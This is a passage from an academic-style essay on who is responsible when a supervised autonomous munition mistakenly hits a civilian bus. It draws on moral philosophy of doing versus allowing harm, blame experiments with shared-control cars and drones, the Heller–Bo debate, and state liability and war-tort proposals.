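Two situations remain. In the first, the sergeant checks the road, has good reason to trust the link, and launches a munition with a very low error rate. Then, without warning, the enemy starts jamming to protect its vehicles, not knowing about the bus. Nobody seems to have done wrong, so this is closer to an accident than to a failure of justice, unless one accepts Sparrow's first premise in its strictest form.

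In the second case, the five-second window resulted from many people's small decisions. The army as an institution behaved badly, but no member did anything serious enough to justify a conviction. This gap is more troubling, and blaming the operator would only hide it.

### Cause, blame and conviction

People often treat three separate claims about the operator as one: that the operator caused the deaths, that the operator deserves blame, and that a court may convict. The table considers each claim separately for operators who had no earlier warning and no other way to protect the bus.

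| Operator | Did failing to stop the munition cause the deaths? | Does the operator deserve blame? | May a court convict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: recognises the bus and leaves the button alone | Yes | Yes, for the deaths | Possibly, of a war crime or homicide |
| C: is alert but has no time to react | No | No | No |
| D: presses the dead button | No | No | No |
| D: has wandered off | No | Yes, for neglecting the watch | Yes, of dereliction of duty in US military law |
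| D: wants the bus hit, and does not know that the link is dead | No | Yes, for choosing not to try | Perhaps of an attempt, in some countries |

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a man who sees a child drowning and decides not to help, unaware that sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. They conclude that he is responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save the child. The last operator is in a similar position because the jamming would have made any attempt to intervene fail, so the operator can be a terrible person and still not be responsible for what happened to the bus.

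### Doing harm and allowing it

Even when the abort button works, people disagree about how much responsibility an operator bears just for being able to press it. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philippa Foot argued that duties not to injure people are generally stricter than duties to help them. On this view, if an operator who lets the munition continue only allows the deaths, that is less serious than what a gunner does by firing at the bus.

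James Rachels attacked the distinction between killing and letting die in 1975 with two cases. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and watches. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first. The example is persuasive about people who want a death and could prevent it without giving anything up, like the worst operator in version B. It is much less useful for cases where helping requires a sacrifice. Most people believe they may keep both kidneys while a stranger dies for lack of one, but not that they may take a stranger's kidney.

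The American philosopher Warren Quinn described a case in 1989 that is closer to a supervised weapon. A train on automatic control is on its way to rescue five people when someone takes over as driver. A man is trapped on the track ahead. The new driver could brake but lets the train run on, because stopping would end the rescue. Quinn counted this as doing harm, since the driver wants the train to keep moving and its movement kills the man.

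By Quinn's test, a corporal who takes over the console and lets the munition hit the bus so that the attack can continue has done harm, even without launching anything. A corporal who freezes, or doesn't bother to press the abort button, has only allowed harm. This is still a more serious failure than a bystander's, because the army relied on the corporal to act. Operators are therefore responsible for the deaths only if they could have intervened, but how serious their failure is depends on their role and reasons.

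### Experiments on shared control

Experiments with cars give some idea of how ordinary people assign blame. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) ran five studies in which Americans read about a car that killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a second driver who was meant to correct errors, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver on 100-point scales.

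When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. But when the main driver stayed on a fatal course and the second failed to intervene, the 786 participants in the first study rated humans about 17 points higher on blame than machines.

In the second study, a fully automated car and its maker scored 75.6 for blame. The score fell to 59.5 when a human supervisor could have overridden the car but also failed to swerve, although the car had made the same mistake. This is roughly what Elish would predict.

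The size of the effect is less certain. Ratings of the human and the machine differed by about 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles, but by under 3 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000. Having the last chance to act did not consistently increase blame. The first three studies combined ratings of blame and of who caused the death, so their results cannot show which of the two changed. Awad and colleagues nevertheless worry that juries would be too lenient toward manufacturers.

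An experiment using a military scenario suggests that soldiers may have an excuse that drivers lack. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people to judge a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone that had to decide whether to launch a strike that endangered a child. Among participants willing to make moral judgments about the machines, more than 80% thought the strike should go ahead, whether a human or a machine was deciding. But they blamed the pilot and the machines differently, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision.

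Neither experiment tested nominal control, because the supervisors in the car studies had made a real mistake and the drone study had no supervisor. A better test would give participants the log from version C, tell only half of them how long a person needs to react, and compare how much blame each group assigns.

### Whether the gap is any larger than before

In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and feels no fear. He bases his view that a responsibility gap matters only if it is larger than the existing one on ordinary accidents of war. In an example that Bo quotes, a soldier fires a normally reliable cruise missile without suspecting a fault. The missile malfunctions and kills civilians, but the soldier has committed no crime.

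"Larger" is ambiguous here. Suppose, with invented figures, that human gunners mistakenly hit 100 civilian vehicles and courts could convict somebody for 10 of those strikes. Supervised munitions doing the same work hit 40, and courts could convict somebody for one. The number of strikes for which nobody could be convicted falls from 90 to 39, but their share rises from 90% to 97.5%. Heller can fairly call this progress, since 60 fewer vehicles are hit. But if the prospect of punishment helps make armies careful, the higher share still matters, because it would make the remaining 40 strikes harder to reduce.

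Part of Bo's 2025 answer in the Harvard National Security Journal is that human and machine errors cannot be counted separately like this. She cites Jonathan Kwik's idea of a forced error, a human mistake that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. She also cites reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that nominates people as targets. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. If such a check misses a civilian, it is hard to say whether the person or the machine made the error.

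Bo fears both that nobody will answer for such deaths and that courts will wrongly blame operators, as people did with pilots. She wants accountability to reflect the whole system of people and machines. That is a sensible aim for an inquiry, but a criminal court has to judge each person's guilt individually.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that a state may use an autonomous weapon only where the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as human soldiers would, and that the state must prove this. He adds that trusting a machine too much does harm only when the machine is wrong, and that when it is right, the harm comes from a human who distrusts it. He therefore wants people in the loop only when the weapon is untrustworthy.

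Heller's rule would affect the accountability gap, though he does not return to it in this reply. Removing the supervisor from a reliable weapon removes the person most likely to be blamed unfairly. But in the rare case where the weapon hit a bus, there would also be no operator who could fairly be held responsible.

### Responsibility without a guilty person

A state can be responsible for a strike even if no soldier is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. On Gaeta's account, the state is responsible for the strike on the bus in every version. Boutin looks for a causal link to human conduct. As Gaeta summarises her view, the relevant conduct is that of the political and military leaders who authorised the weapon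 and set its limits, not that of someone with only a limited ability to abort.

A state is responsible only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaks a rule. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines a base whose defensive weapon mistakes fleeing villagers with machetes for attackers. If the commander has sentries check and they make the same honest mistake, she thinks the state has arguably broken no rule, provided it took every other feasible precaution. If the weapon fires without a check, the state is responsible. In 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission similarly accepted that shelling had damaged civilian property but found no proof of unlawful attacks. As noted earlier, Gaeta disagrees about honest mistakes.

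Version C looks more like the unchecked attack, because a check doesn't count as a precaution if nobody has time to perform it. Version D could be different, because the attack was carefully prepared and the jamming was unexpected. On Pacholska's view, the gap would then come from IHL itself and would also exist for an ordinary bomb.

State responsibility offers the families official recognition of a wrong and a right to reparation, but the claim usually belongs to their government, which may not pursue it. States often make voluntary payments instead, without admitting responsibility. These payments reach the families sooner but come without a finding about what happened.

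Crootof's "war torts" would give the families in version C a firmer basis for compensation. Tort law lets people claim for injuries whether or not they resulted from a crime. She defines a war tort as a serious violation of IHL for which a state is responsible, and argues for strict liability, under which victims need not prove fault. The families would therefore not have to show who chose the five-second window. The army would also gain nothing by portraying the operator as slow, because it would have to pay either way.

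The 2016 definition still requires a violation, so a state could use the honest-mistake argument. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks, which would remove that defence. The obstacle is political. She notes that states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force. The International Criminal Court can already order reparations, but only against a convicted person, so it cannot order them when nobody is guilty.

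Compensation also has limits that better drafting would not fix. If compensating the victims when a bus is occasionally hit costs less than buying jam-resistant links, an army may choose to pay the compensation instead. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, an essay on lethal autonomous weapons, starts from the idea that people should be able to hold other people to account for killings, and a payment from a defence ministry is a poor substitute for that. And if the corporal in version B recognised the bus and let the strike go ahead, the state's payment to the families would leave that crime unpunished.
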